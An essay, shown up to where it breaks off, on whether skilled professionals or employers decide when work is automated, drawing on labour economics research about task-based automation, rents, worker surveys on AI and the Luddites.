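# Who decides when work is automated: skilled professions and unskilled occupations compared

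## The claim, and what it means to choose an outcome

Automation means that a machine or program takes over a task that a person did before. A common claim is that employers impose automation on unskilled workers, who must adapt or leave, while skilled professionals can choose whether to adopt or resist a new tool. The claim has mattered more since programs began to do parts of the work of doctors, lawyers, translators and programmers. If it is right, people in those occupations have a choice about AI that weavers and telephone operators never had. Otherwise, they may be relying on protection that they don't have, or that comes from something other than their skill.

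Suppose a mill hand arrives at work to find that the owner has replaced her old machine with a new one without asking her. She can learn to operate it, at whatever wage the owner sets, or look for another job. Now suppose a hospital department offers a doctor a program that reads photographs of skin. *The Future of the Professions* (Susskind and Susskind, 2018) describes an earlier Stanford system that could tell from a photograph whether a lesion was cancerous, as accurately as leading dermatologists. The doctor can use the program or rely on her own judgment.

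The two women differ in training, but also in pay, in whether their work legally requires a licence, in who is held responsible for a mistake, and in how closely anyone watches them work. Comparing them therefore cannot show which of these differences gives the doctor her freedom.

It also leaves open what "choosing" means. In the sense relevant to the claim, a worker chooses an outcome if she could have changed it by deciding differently, with consequences she could bear. The mill hand doesn't choose in this sense, because the machine stays whether or not she stays. The doctor does choose for one patient's photograph, but it is harder to say whether she chooses anything larger.

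### Tasks, skills and licences

Economists who study automation look at tasks before they look at jobs. *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets* (Autor, 2013) defines a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, such as reading a scan or setting a line of type, and a skill as a worker's stock of capabilities for performing tasks. A job is a bundle of tasks, and a machine usually takes over only some of them. Autor's example is the airport check-in machine, which issues boarding passes and assigns seats in place of the gate agent, while the same wave of technology helps the agent find another flight for a stranded passenger faster. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) similarly defines automation as capital replacing labour in tasks that labour used to do. A job can therefore continue to exist after many of its tasks are automated, though its pay and the number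 of people who hold it may change.

Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could do, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Readers easily mistake it for a forecast. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the policy debate about AI and work to a single set of scores from 2023. A team led by OpenAI researchers produced those scores, counting a task as exposed if a language model could cut the time it took by at least half without lowering quality. The scores measured technical feasibility in early 2023, and they depended on which model did the rating. Lund and colleagues cite a replication of the same method with three newer models, which found a 3.6-fold divergence in average exposure. Even a perfect score would measure only how much of a doctor's work a program could do, not who decides whether the program does it.

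Skilled work is work that takes long training to do acceptably. It often pays well, and it often requires a licence, which is legal permission to do work that is forbidden without it. In licensed occupations, the law usually lists the acts that only licence-holders may perform, and this list is the occupation's scope of practice. But training, pay and licensing do not always go together, as a rough sorting of five jobs shows.

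| Job | Training needed | Pay | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-loom weaver, Britain, early 1800s | Short for plain cloth, years for fancy cloth | Good around 1800, very poor by the 1830s | None |
| Telephone operator, manual exchange | Weeks | Modest | None |
| Translator | Years | Middling and uneven | Usually none, except for some court and official work |
| Barber, United States | About a year or less | Modest | Required in most states |
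| Anaesthetist | A medical degree and years of specialist training | High | Required |

Only the anaesthetist has all three, and the telephone operator has none. The weaver's pay collapsed, though a man who wove fancy cloth in 1835 knew no less about it than he had in 1800. The translator and the barber are the most useful pair for examining the claim about automation. A translator needs years of study, but in most places anyone may legally offer the same service. A barber learns the trade fairly quickly, but in most US states it is illegal to work as one without a licence. If the power to resist a machine comes from skill, the translator ought to be better placed than the barber, and if it comes from the licence, the barber ought to be.

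A profession is a skilled occupation that largely sets its own standards and decides who is qualified. Freidson, in *Theory and the Professions*, reports that some sociologists and critics see little value in the word for telling one type of occupation from another. Self-government is the feature that matters when asking who decides about a machine, and it comes from both expertise and law. Susskind and Susskind describe a "grand bargain" in which citizens and the state let a profession provide certain services, often to the exclusion of everyone else, and trust it in return to act as gatekeeper to a body of practical expertise. The encyclopedia article *Medical Personnel* attributes much of medicine's strength to a legal monopoly, granted by the state and run through licensing, over admitting patients to hospital, prescribing drugs and ordering laboratory procedures. On that account, some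 of the authority that seems to come from knowledge is granted by the government, which can amend it.

### Five decisions

The outcome of a new technology depends on at least five decisions, made by different people, so a group of workers may control some of them and not others.

Developers and their investors decide what to build, and the people whose tasks the program will do seldom take part in that decision. Buyers, such as mill owners, hospital managers, law firm partners and self-employed translators, decide whether to buy it. They compare the cost of the machine with the cost of labour, which is why, as Autor notes, Nissan uses far fewer robots in its Indian factory than in Japan. Legislators, regulators and courts decide what the law permits, including whether anyone without a licence may act on the program's output. The person doing the work, or a supervisor, decides whether to use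 the tool in a given case.

If a machine halves the cost of a yard of cloth, the gain may go to the owner as profit, to customers as lower prices, or to the remaining workers as higher pay or shorter hours. Often nobody deliberately chooses how it is divided. Competition between mills may pass most of it to customers, whatever the owner and the workers would have liked. Losses can also spread without anyone choosing them. Autor describes how a machine that takes over one group's tasks can lower that group's wages even as total output rises, because the displaced workers move into tasks for which they are less well suited. Each of them stands to lose a rent, the economist's term for the part of a wage above what the worker could earn in the next best job. A specialist whose training is worthless elsewhere may therefore lose much more than someone who could earn nearly the same in another job.

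A program does a given piece of work only if someone builds it, someone buys it, the law allows it and someone uses it, so a firm refusal at any of these steps stops it there. But a refusal applies only where the refuser has authority. If one hospital declines to buy the skin program, another can still buy it. A doctor who never opens it withholds it only from her own patients. Customers may also bypass an occupation, meaning that they get a service without the workers who used to provide it. Susskind and Susskind counted almost 48 million Americans who used online tax software instead of a traditional tax adviser, which they could do without any adviser's agreement.

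### Exit, voice, veto and discretion

Workers can influence these decisions in four ways. Two of them, exit and voice, take their names from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), and Freeman and Medoff applied them to employment in *The Two Faces of Unionism* (1979). At work, exit means quitting, and voice means staying and discussing with the employer which conditions should change. In Freeman and Medoff's example, a diner whose soup is too salty can find another restaurant or tell the chef.

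Exit puts pressure on an employer who minds losing the worker. Freeman and Medoff point out that where quitting is the main signal, a firm responds to the worker who is about to leave, usually a younger and more mobile one, and can within limits ignore older workers who are effectively stuck. They list skill and knowledge that do not transfer to another firm among the things that hold older workers in place. Skill therefore does not always strengthen a worker's position, and someone who has spent thirty years mastering one mill's machinery may have less power of exit than a newcomer. Threatening to leave can also backfire, because an employer who cannot keep staff has one more reason to automate.

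An employer can fire a worker who uses voice. Freeman and Medoff therefore call individual protest dangerous, and note that US courts at the time read labour law as protecting workers from retaliation when they acted together but not when they acted alone. Their remedy is collective voice through a trade union. Lewin objects that they stress voice and neglect power, which any account of conflict at work must include. The objection is a good one for automation, because a staff committee may have the right to comment on a new machine, but management can read the comments carefully and install the machine anyway.

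A veto is power in Lewin's sense, because its holder can stop a thing from happening by forbidding it. Discretion is the authority to decide case by case without asking anyone. The doctor with the skin photograph has discretion, as does a mathematician who leaves a proof-finding program unopened. Discretion covers only the patient or proof at hand, though it can feel like a veto to the person who holds it. Somebody else decides whether the department keeps the program and how many doctors it employs next year. Discretion can grow into something close to a veto if a whole occupation uses it the same way, because a hospital will not keep paying for a program that nobody opens. That requires agreement, or at least a shared habit, and a few colleagues who are enthusiastic about the program are enough to upset it.

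When people say that a group of workers "resisted" a machine, they may mean that the workers kept it from ever doing the work, delayed it, or set its terms: who runs it, at what speed and for what pay, and what happens to those it displaces. Blocking the machine is not always the best outcome for the workers. A ten-year delay is worth about as much as a permanent ban to a worker of fifty-five, but it may be worse than no delay for an apprentice of eighteen, since it encourages her to train for a job that will disappear in mid-career. A group that accepts the machine and secures part of the saving may also do better than one that keeps it out and loses its customers to a rival that uses it.

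### Wanting and deciding

A worker can object strongly to a machine and still have no say in whether it is used. Research on what workers want from AI therefore needs careful reading, because a recorded preference can be mistaken for a decision.

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) provides the fullest example, WORKBank, a database built from the answers of 1,500 US workers about 844 tasks in 104 occupations. The tasks came from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people in each occupation do. Shao and colleagues kept only tasks that people do regularly and can do on a computer. Each worker talked about their job in a short audio interview, then rated tasks they knew first-hand. Before rating a task, they had to consider how much they enjoyed it and whether losing it would threaten their job. The main rating, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely),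 was how much they would want an AI system to do the task for them if it could do it completely. In addition, 52 AI researchers and practitioners judged how far existing systems could do each task.

Workers were open to automating many of their tasks. The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of tasks, and favourable workers most often said that automation would free their time for more valuable work. Tax preparers gave scheduling client appointments the maximum rating of 5.00. Workers in both skilled and unskilled occupations were reluctant to automate some tasks. Among the lowest ratings were 1.50 for ticket agents tracing lost baggage, 1.50 for logistics analysts contacting potential suppliers, and 1.60 for editors writing stories and articles.

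Shao and colleagues used the two sets of ratings to sort the tasks into four zones. Their "Red Light" zone, with 31.64% of the tasks, holds those that experts thought AI could do but workers did not want it to do. Another 12.56% were tasks that workers wanted to keep and that AI could not yet do well. These shares depend on the cutoff for counting a task as wanted automation. The two wanted zones together hold 55.8% of tasks, but only 46.1% scored above the midpoint, so they include some tasks that workers rated at or below it. A stricter cutoff would count more tasks as unwanted.

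Lund and colleagues read the Red Light zone as a set of cases in which exposure overstates likely adoption. They argue that a score that ignores workers' desire for automation will predict too much displacement in fields where workers retain agency over how they do their work. The argument depends on that agency, which the survey did not measure. WORKBank records how ticket agents feel about automating baggage tracing, but not whether an airline would have to consider their views, and their answers did not bind any employer.

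Shao and colleagues compared workers' wishes with one of the five decisions, what to build. They used a language model to match AI companies backed by Y Combinator, a US investor in start-ups, with the tasks each company's product was meant to serve. Of these matches, 41.0% were with tasks that workers did not want automated. Such tasks make up 44.2% of the database, so choosing tasks at random would have produced about the same share. The matching is rough, and start-ups are only one part of the industry, but within those limits workers' wishes seem to have had almost no influence on what investors funded.

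Workers' wishes can gain influence if someone with power acts on them. In May 2026, Stanford SALT Lab announced JobBench on its website, *Future of Work with AI Agents*. JobBench is a standard test for AI agents that draws on the work that experts in real professions want to delegate. A developer who trained agents to do well on it would be building something closer to what workers asked for, but would still be free to use a different test.

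WORKBank has other limits. It covers only computer work, so it leaves out barbers and most of what an anaesthetist does. The experts' judgements date from early 2025, and AI systems have improved a great deal since, so some unwanted tasks that were then out of reach will now be in the Red Light zone. People who did the same task also disagreed with each other. After allowing for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, Shao and colleagues could attribute only about 5% of the remaining variation in ratings to differences between tasks. That figure rose to about 40% in a subset of 238 tasks with clearer ratings, partly because they had picked the subset for agreement among raters, though the Red Light share hardly changed. An occupation's apparent preference is an average over people who would vote in different ways, and they would need some way to reach a common position before they could use a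 veto.

### A nurse and a clerk

Two invented cases are somewhat hard to fit to these definitions. Suppose a hospital runs a program that estimates every patient's risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Nurses must answer each alert. A nurse who judges that the patient is well may override the program by recording a reason, but she may not switch it off.

Using a tool in a given case involves two decisions, whether to run the program and whether to follow its answer. The nurse makes only the second, so she has discretion over the patient's care but not over the tool. The program takes up her time whatever she thinks of it, and management can count her overrides. Her discretion can also shrink without any change in the rule. If every override requires five minutes of typing and a conversation with a supervisor, a tired nurse at four in the morning will accept alerts she would otherwise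 have rejected. The doctor who may leave her skin program unopened has much more freedom. Both women have long training and a licence, so the difference must come from something else, most obviously what each one's employer lets her decide.

The other case is a warehouse clerk whose employer plans to automate his job and offers him two years' pay to leave. He signs, and is pleased with the deal. Whether he chose the outcome depends on what would have happened had he refused, which the wording of the letter he signed may not reveal. If he would have kept his job, he had a veto over his own displacement and sold it for two years' pay. If he would have lost the job anyway with a month's notice, the employer chose the outcome and he chose only between two payments.

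The claim is about control, which is separate from welfare. The clerk may well be better off than before, with or without a veto, and a self-employed translator who freely decides not to use any translation software may go broke as her clients leave. The fact that professionals have prospered alongside past machines, or that unskilled workers have suffered from them, therefore does not by itself show who decided.

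### The argument in four premises

Set out as an argument, the claim rests on four premises:

1. In unskilled work the employer decides.
2. Skill makes a worker hard to replace.
3. Professionals hold powers that other workers lack.
4. Those powers settle the outcome.

The first premise is easier to believe of one mill hand acting alone than of all the mill hands stopping work on the same morning. A stoppage can cost the owner a lot of money even when the work is quick to learn, and short training doesn't prevent workers from acting together.

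The second premise is used in two senses. Long training makes it slow and expensive to find another person who can do the work, but it doesn't necessarily make it hard to find a machine that can. Susskind and Susskind argue that professionals often misjudge what machines can do because they believe a machine can match an expert only by copying the way the expert thinks, a mistake they call the AI fallacy. They made it themselves in the 1980s, when they thought that no computer could beat the best chess players because such players cannot explain how they choose their moves. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov using a very different method from his, examining up to 330 million moves a second.

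The third premise is plainly true of anaesthetists, but the source of their powers is uncertain. If the powers come from the licence, or from membership of a well-organised group, then a skilled worker who has neither is in roughly the same position as the mill hand was, and the claim is wrong to divide workers by skill. The case of anaesthetists cannot settle this, because they have both the training and the licence. Evidence has to come from workers who have one without the other, such as translators and barbers, and from unskilled workers who have organised.

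The argument depends most on the fourth premise. A profession may control who practises and how its members use their tools, yet have no influence over what developers build or where customers go. Susskind and Susskind describe two futures. In one, professionals use technology to do their traditional work more efficiently. In the other, capable systems take over professional tasks, either on their own or when used by people quite unlike today's doctors and lawyers. They expect the two to coexist for some time and the second to dominate in the long run. They also observe that people outside the professions, often in technology start-ups, already drive many of the changes under way. They base this forecast on case studies and give no date for the "long run". But it shows how the fourth premise could fail while the third remains true, since a profession could keep all its current powers over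 its own members and still lose the work to people outside it.

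## How employers decide which tasks to automate

According to the first premise, the employer decides what to automate in unskilled work. In the model economists most often use to study automation, the employer decides this in skilled work too. Economists built the model to explain wages and employment, so they had little reason to ask what a worker may refuse. The model still explains well why an employer buys a machine for one task and not another. It also raises a problem for the second and third premises, because some of the things that strengthen a worker's position also make her expensive.

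### The cost rule

Autor, Levy and Murnane began this line of work in 2003. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) summarises their argument that conventional computers were suited to routine tasks because they followed clearly specified rules quickly and accurately. Routine tasks are those that people perform by the same set steps in a stable setting. People kept doing the tasks that called for discretion or improvisation, because nobody could write down the rules for them. A routine task in this sense can still require skill. Reconciling a bank statement, for example, is routine but takes some training. Computers could not clean a hotel room, although that work takes little training.

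Later versions of the model add the question of cost. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2024), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, assume that a firm produces each unit of a task by the cheapest method available. Write *c* for the machine's cost per unit, *w* for the worker's hourly wage and *a* for the number of units she produces in an hour. The firm automates the task if

*c* < *w* / *a*

Suppose an insurer pays a claims examiner $30 an hour and she settles ten claims an hour, so each claim costs $3.00 in labour. If a program can settle claims to the same standard for $2.50 each, the insurer buys it. If no machine could do the task, the wage wouldn't affect this decision.

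The rule depends only on the examiner's pay and speed. The model leaves out whether she agrees, objects or leaves the program unopened. In an extension of their model, Acemoglu and Restrepo consider workers who differ in skill. Because pay rises in proportion to output, the decision to automate is the same for the best worker in a group as for the worst. For example, a more experienced colleague who settles twenty claims an hour for $60 also costs $3.00 a claim, so the insurer replaces her on the same terms.

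Skill therefore protects a worker only if it keeps *c* high, because machines do the task badly or at great expense. For decades many experts had this protection because they could not fully explain how they did their work, so nobody could program a machine to do it. Autor and Thompson argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that AI differs profoundly from earlier machines on this point, since it can learn from examples what nobody has spelled out as rules. If they are right, the second premise depended, for some occupations, on a technical limit that their members did not control.

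### What happens to pay

Automation affects wages in two opposite ways. When an insurer automates claims handling, its costs fall and it can charge less. Its customers then have more to spend on other things, which increases demand for workers of all kinds. This productivity effect raises wages. The displacement effect lowers them, because claims examiners and people with similar skills have fewer tasks to do and compete harder for the ones that remain.

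In the simplest version of Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, where displaced workers cannot move into other groups' tasks and wages contain no rents, the percentage change in a group's pay is approximately

(growth in total output − share of the group's tasks lost) / λ

λ measures how easily producers can substitute one task's output for another's, and Acemoglu and Restrepo set it at 0.5. At that value, if automation takes 10% of a group's tasks and raises total output by 1%, the productivity effect adds 2% to the group's pay and the displacement effect subtracts 20%. Output would have to grow by 10% for the group's pay to hold steady. Everyone shares the productivity effect, but the displacement effect falls first on the people who did the task.

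Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 500 groups of US workers between 1980 and 2016, defined by education, sex, age, race or ethnicity, and immigrant status. After they allowed for education, sex and shifts between industries, a group that lost ten percentage points more of its tasks had a relative fall in wages of about 20%. They could not observe lost tasks directly, so they estimated them by assuming that firms automated only routine tasks in these years, and that within an industry all groups lost routine work at the same rate.

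By this measure, workers with postgraduate degrees lost few tasks, while those in the middle and lower middle of the wage distribution lost 15% to 20% of theirs. The cost rule predicts this pattern for a period when computers could do little beyond routine work, even if professionals had no choice about automation. The pattern also resembles what people would expect from the common claim that professionals do have a choice.

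New kinds of work can make up for some of the loss. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson cite an estimate that more than six in ten US workers in 2018 were in specialties that did not exist in 1940. But much of the new work after 1980 was in professional, technical and managerial jobs, which often required far more formal education than the displaced factory and office workers had.

### When part of the wage is a rent

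If the examiner earns $30 an hour and her next best job would pay $24, the $6 difference is a rent. It may come from a union contract, a licensing rule that limits the number of competitors, or an employer who pays above the market rate to keep staff loyal and hard-working. Acemoglu and Restrepo do not count extra pay for specialised skills or unpleasant conditions as rent.

The insurer compares the $3.00 it pays the examiner to settle a claim with the $2.50 the program costs. When the examiner settles the claim, society gives up only what she would have produced in those six minutes at her other job, which is $2.40 if the wage there reflects her output. The program uses $2.50 of resources. The insurer has followed the cost rule correctly, but it has replaced the method that is cheaper for society with the more expensive one. On each claim, the insurer saves 50 cents, the examiner loses 60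 cents, and society loses 10 cents' worth of output.

Raising her pay from $24 to $30 made the program worth buying, because the insurer would have kept her at any wage below $25. A group that can raise its wage but has no say over machines gives its employer a reason to buy them. This is a serious problem for the third premise, because bargaining power is supposed to be one of the powers that protect professionals.

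If the examiner offered to work for $24.50, she would still earn more than in her next best job, and the insurer would pay 5 cents less per claim than for the program. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that wages do not adjust in this way. A national contract or a licensing board may have fixed the rate, and one examiner cannot renegotiate it. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that employment stays at its efficient level in models where employers and workers bargain efficiently over both employment and pay. A worker who can bargain this way has some control over the machine, since she can keep it out by accepting lower pay. But once the program costs less than $2.40 a claim, she can match it only by working for less than she could earn elsewhere. A union can also bargain about the machine itself, as the typographers did when they held a veto over typesetting equipment.

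Acemoglu and Restrepo looked for lost rents in two ways. First, they sorted the workers within each group by pay. Workers near the bottom should hold jobs that pay no rent, so they should lose only from the general fall in demand for the group's work. Those further up should lose more, because their jobs pay rents that firms can save by automating. The wage data mostly fit this prediction. For every ten percentage points of tasks lost, wages between the 5th and 40th percentiles of a group fell by about 16% relative to less exposed groups, while wages between the 70th and 90th percentiles fell by 25% to 30%. At the 99th percentile, wages fell about as little as at the bottom, which Acemoglu and Restrepo explain in their model by assuming that some of the best-paid jobs could not be automated.

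Their second method was to identify jobs with high rents and check whether exposed groups had left them. Two signs of a rent are that displaced workers take a large pay cut in their next job and that people rarely quit. Exposed workers had moved into jobs with higher quit rates, which is evidence against the idea that their old jobs had paid well only because the work was unpleasant. Across the measures, the jobs that automation eliminated had paid between 19% and about 45% more than the workers' alternatives, with a central estimate of 35%. The examiner's rent is fairly modest by comparison, since her $30 is 25% above her alternative.

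The estimates were similar for workers with and without college degrees: once a machine could do a task, a degree did not make the rent any safer. Workers without degrees lost much more in total because automation reached more of their tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute 52% of the rise in wage inequality between groups over the whole period to automation. Ten of those 52 percentage points come from lost rents.

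They also estimate that lost rents cancelled 60% to 90% of the productivity gains from automation. This figure is much less secure than the evidence that workers lost rents. It depends on their assumption that each automated task became 30% cheaper to perform, a number they took from studies of industrial robots and applied to every industry. In the simple version of their formula, a 35% rent and a 30% saving mean that lost rents cancel about 86% of the gains. If the true saving were 60%, they would cancel about 43%.

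Some managers may automate to shift income from workers to owners. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson describe a firm whose profitable product depends on its staff's specialised knowledge, which lets them command high pay. The owners gain from technology that makes these workers easier to replace, even if it lowers the firm's total output, as long as the owners' larger share more than makes up for the loss. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson also suggest that managers in conflict with a union may buy machines to weaken it.

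### The cost of checking the machine

Now suppose someone has to check each of the program's decisions, because the law requires it or the insurer is afraid of mistakes. A checker who earns $45 an hour and reviews 60 claims an hour adds $0.75 to the cost of each claim. This raises the program's cost to $3.25 per claim, so the insurer keeps the examiner and continues to pay the rent.

The table sets this case beside some variations.

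| Change to the original case | Labour cost per claim | Machine cost per claim | What the insurer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.50 | Automates |
| The examiner works twice as fast for twice the pay | $3.00 | $2.50 | Automates |
| The examiner accepts $24.50 an hour | $2.45 | $2.50 | Keeps her |
| A checker reviews every claim | $3.00 | $3.25 | Keeps her |
| A checker reviews every claim, and the program's price falls to $2.00 | $3.00 | $2.75 | Automates |

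As the last row shows, a checking requirement postpones automation only while the machine remains expensive. The insurer will also buy the program at its original price if the checker gets through more than 90 claims an hour, because she then adds less than 50 cents to the cost of each. Checkers in a hurry may miss more errors, however, so a checking requirement may not guarantee careful checking.

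An AI system can become cheaper for employers without any improvement in the program. In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, Banerjee and Singh (2026) divide the system's cost into a large sum for training, a small sum for each use, and the expected cost of failures. As more firms adopt the system, each pays a smaller share of the training cost. In their model, one insurer's decision to buy can therefore make the system cheaper for the next insurer, whose examiners had no part in the first insurer's decision. The paper is theoretical and includes no data on actual firms.

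Estimates of the harm a failure would cause also depend on who makes them. In *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (Gao and Huang, 2026), four small language models scored 2,087 work activities on how harmful a mistake would be, and 31 human experts rated a sample of 100. Where the models disagreed, the experts in law and management gave an average risk of 2.86 out of 5, against 2.51 from the models. Managers who expect to answer for a mistake may therefore keep people on a task that a program could do. Gao and Huang also rated hands-on trades and caring jobs as highly resistant to automation, partly because their scoring rule counts an activity as impossible to automate if a failure could injure or kill someone.

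### Which part of the job goes

The cost rule deals with one task at a time, but the examiner's job may also include interviewing claimants and negotiating with garages. The job's value after automation depends on which tasks remain. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, explain this with two assumptions. First, tasks can be ranked by the expertise they require, so that a worker can do every task at or below her own level and none above it. Second, everyone in an occupation must be able to do all its remaining tasks. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who can hold the job.

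If a machine takes over an occupation's hardest tasks, more people qualify for the job and the pay falls. Automating the easy tasks raises pay, because the workers who stay spend more of their time on difficult work and fewer candidates qualify. The same task can be hard for one occupation and easy for another. Autor and Thompson give the example of proofreading, which is expert work for an editorial assistant but a minor chore for a professor. A program that proofreads could therefore lower the assistant's pay and raise the professor's.

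They illustrate the argument with two clerical occupations that computers changed between 1980 and 2018. Accounting software took over basic bookkeeping and left accounting clerks with the more complicated problems. Their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Computers took over the skilled part of inventory clerks' work, the pricing and tracking, and left them the counting and stocking. Their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43, and their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million.

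Inventory clerks were paid more than accounting clerks in 1980. Predictions based on pay or exposure to automation would probably have picked the wrong group to do well. Autor and Thompson's explanation does not depend on one group resisting harder than the other. Accounting clerks' pay rose 39%, partly because the people doing the job changed. Half a million of the jobs disappeared, and bookkeepers who could not do the harder work did not get the raise.

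Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 occupations, using official descriptions of their tasks from 1977 and 2018. They counted a task as expert if its description used rare words specific to a field. Where an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between occupations, wages rose by 18%. Employment tended to fall in those occupations and to rise where the required expertise had dropped. Separately, employment tended to rise in occupations that gained tasks and fall in those that lost them. The two effects can offset each other, so an occupation may employ more people even after losing its hardest tasks.

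The vocabulary measure is ingenious but indirect, since a difficult task may have a plain description. Autor and Thompson also accept that there could be another reason for the decline in accounting clerks. Perhaps employers needed only so much accounting, and fewer clerks could do it as each became more productive. Autor and Thompson assume that tasks stay together in one job, suggesting that splitting them up would be inefficient. This assumption is at least as doubtful, because in many workplaces the employer decides how tasks are grouped and could give the difficult accounts to a few specialists and the rest to lower-paid staff.

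Automation can lower the skill an occupation requires and later raise it. Amazon's inventory systems removed much of the thinking from warehouse work. Autor and Thompson suggest that robots may now remove the lifting and packing, leaving fewer but more technical and better-paid jobs. Workers who lost out in the first change will not necessarily get these jobs.

Workers seem to distinguish between losing a chore and losing the part of the job they are paid for. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson note that Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them labour, but went on strike in 2023 with AI among their concerns, because it might do the storytelling itself. The model explains why the screenwriters objected, but it does not include strikes.

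### Resistance through politics

Economists have usually modeled resistance to new technology by giving people political influence. In *Vested Interests in a Positive Theory of Stagnation and Growth* (Krusell and Ríos-Rull, 1996), people who have invested in an existing technology can get the government to prohibit a better one. They decide which policies to support by predicting how today's policy will affect future prices and votes. A group that profits from one innovation gains enough influence to ban the next, and the economy stagnates. Innovation resumes only as members of the group leave the economy, and the long cycle repeats when the new innovators defend their own technology.

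In an earlier draft, Krusell and Rios-Rull's *Choosing Not To Grow* (1992), some people vote against growth because their skills are most valuable when combined with resources that growth would divert to developing new technology. The result assumes that people can't trade votes. If those who gained from growth could pay the others for their support, as an employer might buy out a clerk, both sides could prefer the new technology.

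In these models, workers' skills give them a reason to block a machine, and political influence enables them to do so. This distinction helps in judging the third premise, because unskilled workers can also vote and often outnumber skilled ones. If professionals do better in politics, the reason must be something like organisation, money or laws already in their favour. The models show that voting for a ban can be rational, but they do not show how often voters have obtained one.

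Acemoglu and Robinson, in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, doubt that lost income is the main reason governments block technologies. People who stand to lose money but have no power cannot stop a new technology, and a ruling group that feels secure has no need to, since it can tax the gains. The group most likely to block a technology is one that has power and fears losing it because of the change. Their historical example is the railway, which spread much more slowly in some countries than in others during the nineteenth century. The University of Exeter's *Resistance to Technology Adoption* describes one way of blocking a technology, in which incumbents leave property rights weak to discourage investment in it because people who grow rich from it may challenge their political position. On this view, workers who broke machines had little chance of stopping a technology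 unless a powerful group also feared it.

### Who decides what there is to buy

Politics can also affect which machines exist. Acemoglu's *Nobel Lecture* (2025) sets out a framework in which a society can reach different distributions of resources with the same technology or by choosing a different one. The cost rule leaves out the choice of technology because it treats the machine's price and abilities as fixed.

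In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by extending what workers can do. They imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics, who need vocational training and federal certification. The first tells an untrained person which screw to turn, so airlines no longer need to pay for a mechanic's knowledge. The second helps a trained mechanic diagnose difficult faults, but also lets beginners compete with her sooner. The third helps mechanics learn to maintain spacecraft, a growing field that has almost no workers to displace. A mechanic would have good reason to prefer the third, but the companies that build the tools and the airlines that buy them make the choice.

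Once a tool is built, the employer's purpose can matter more than the tool's design. One start-up's assistant for cleaners with disabilities gives them instructions and checks finished work by camera, and is meant to make them more independent. Amazon's Flex app also directs and monitors its drivers, and can dismiss them. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson guess that there is little technological difference between the two tools, and they do not know whether employers will eventually use the cleaning assistant the way Amazon uses Flex.

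Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson argue that the market produces too few pro-worker tools. The leading AI companies already sell automation software to large businesses, and start-ups build products that those companies or their customers will want. Many developers also see machines that exceed all human abilities as the highest goal of their field. Anyone who expects such machines within a few years has little reason to invest in tools that make a mechanic better at her job. Workers sometimes add to the problem by refusing to learn a new tool. They admit that no authoritative figures exist on how much investment goes in each direction, and they call their assessment informal. It is consistent with the finding by Shao and colleagues that start-ups chose tasks with almost no regard to what workers wanted automated.

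Firms increasingly train AI models on recordings of how their best employees work. A skilled worker might refuse to teach an apprentice who was going to replace her, but she may have no way to stop her employer from using the files and messages she has already produced. She can still do the work, but her skill loses the scarcity that her employer was paying for.

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson say that workers as a group lack a meaningful voice in how AI develops. Their proposals include legal protection for workers' expertise and institutions to give workers a voice. They also want looser licensing, so that a nurse with a good tool may do some of a doctor's tasks. These changes would strengthen a kind of control that any worker could use and weaken licensing, which mainly benefits established practitioners.

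Employers arguably do not have much choice either. If rival insurers settle claims for $2.50 and one continues to pay $3.00, it must charge more or earn less than they do, and it may eventually lose all its customers. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, the firm takes wages as given and picks the cheaper method. An insurer could refuse the program, but it could not bear the consequences for long, so it hardly chooses the outcome any more than the examiner does. The first premise is then misleading about who controls the outcome, even though the employer does sign the purchase order.

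Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson accept part of this reasoning. They agree that firms in a competitive market should buy whatever raises productivity most, and that firms would adopt pro-worker tools if these were available and more profitable. But they argue that managers sometimes pursue a larger share of the profits instead of higher productivity, and that developers may never have built the better tool. This argument is more convincing about developers than about buyers, because a handful of AI companies have the money and market power to try different products, while an insurer with many rivals can only choose among the tools on sale.

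Competition has a different effect when a rule covers the whole industry. An insurer that decides on its own to have every claim checked adds $0.75 to its costs, while its rivals do not. If a rule requires every insurer to do this, none can undercut the others by replacing examiners with the program. The rule would not bind foreign insurers, or customers who used a program at home to settle the matter without an examiner.

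## What skill was worth to workers facing machines, 1800 to 1940

In 1812 the stocking-knitters of the English Midlands asked Parliament for a rule binding every employer in their trade, so that none could undercut the rest. The knitters were skilled, as were the croppers who finished woollen cloth in Yorkshire. If the second premise is right, their long training should have made them hard to replace and given them some power over their employers. Farm labourers and telephone operators learned their work much faster, so their experience tests the first premise, that employers decide when unskilled work is automated.

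### The Luddites and Parliament

Knitters and croppers were the best known of the Luddites, who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 in the name of an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd. The knitters worked at stocking frames, which were complicated hand-driven machines. Most rented their frames and owed the rent whether or not they had work, according to Randall (2006) in *Engines of Mischief*. Merchants called hosiers gave out the work and paid by the piece.

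A traditional stocking came off the frame as a tube. A wider frame made flat cloth, which could be cut and sewn into stockings with a seam at the back. Knitters had long accepted wide frames for making pantaloons. They objected when hosiers began using these frames for stockings, because women and apprentices with little training could do the work. The change lowered the price of the work in the way Autor and Thompson describe for jobs that lose their hardest tasks, although it was not strictly automation, since a person still operated the frame.

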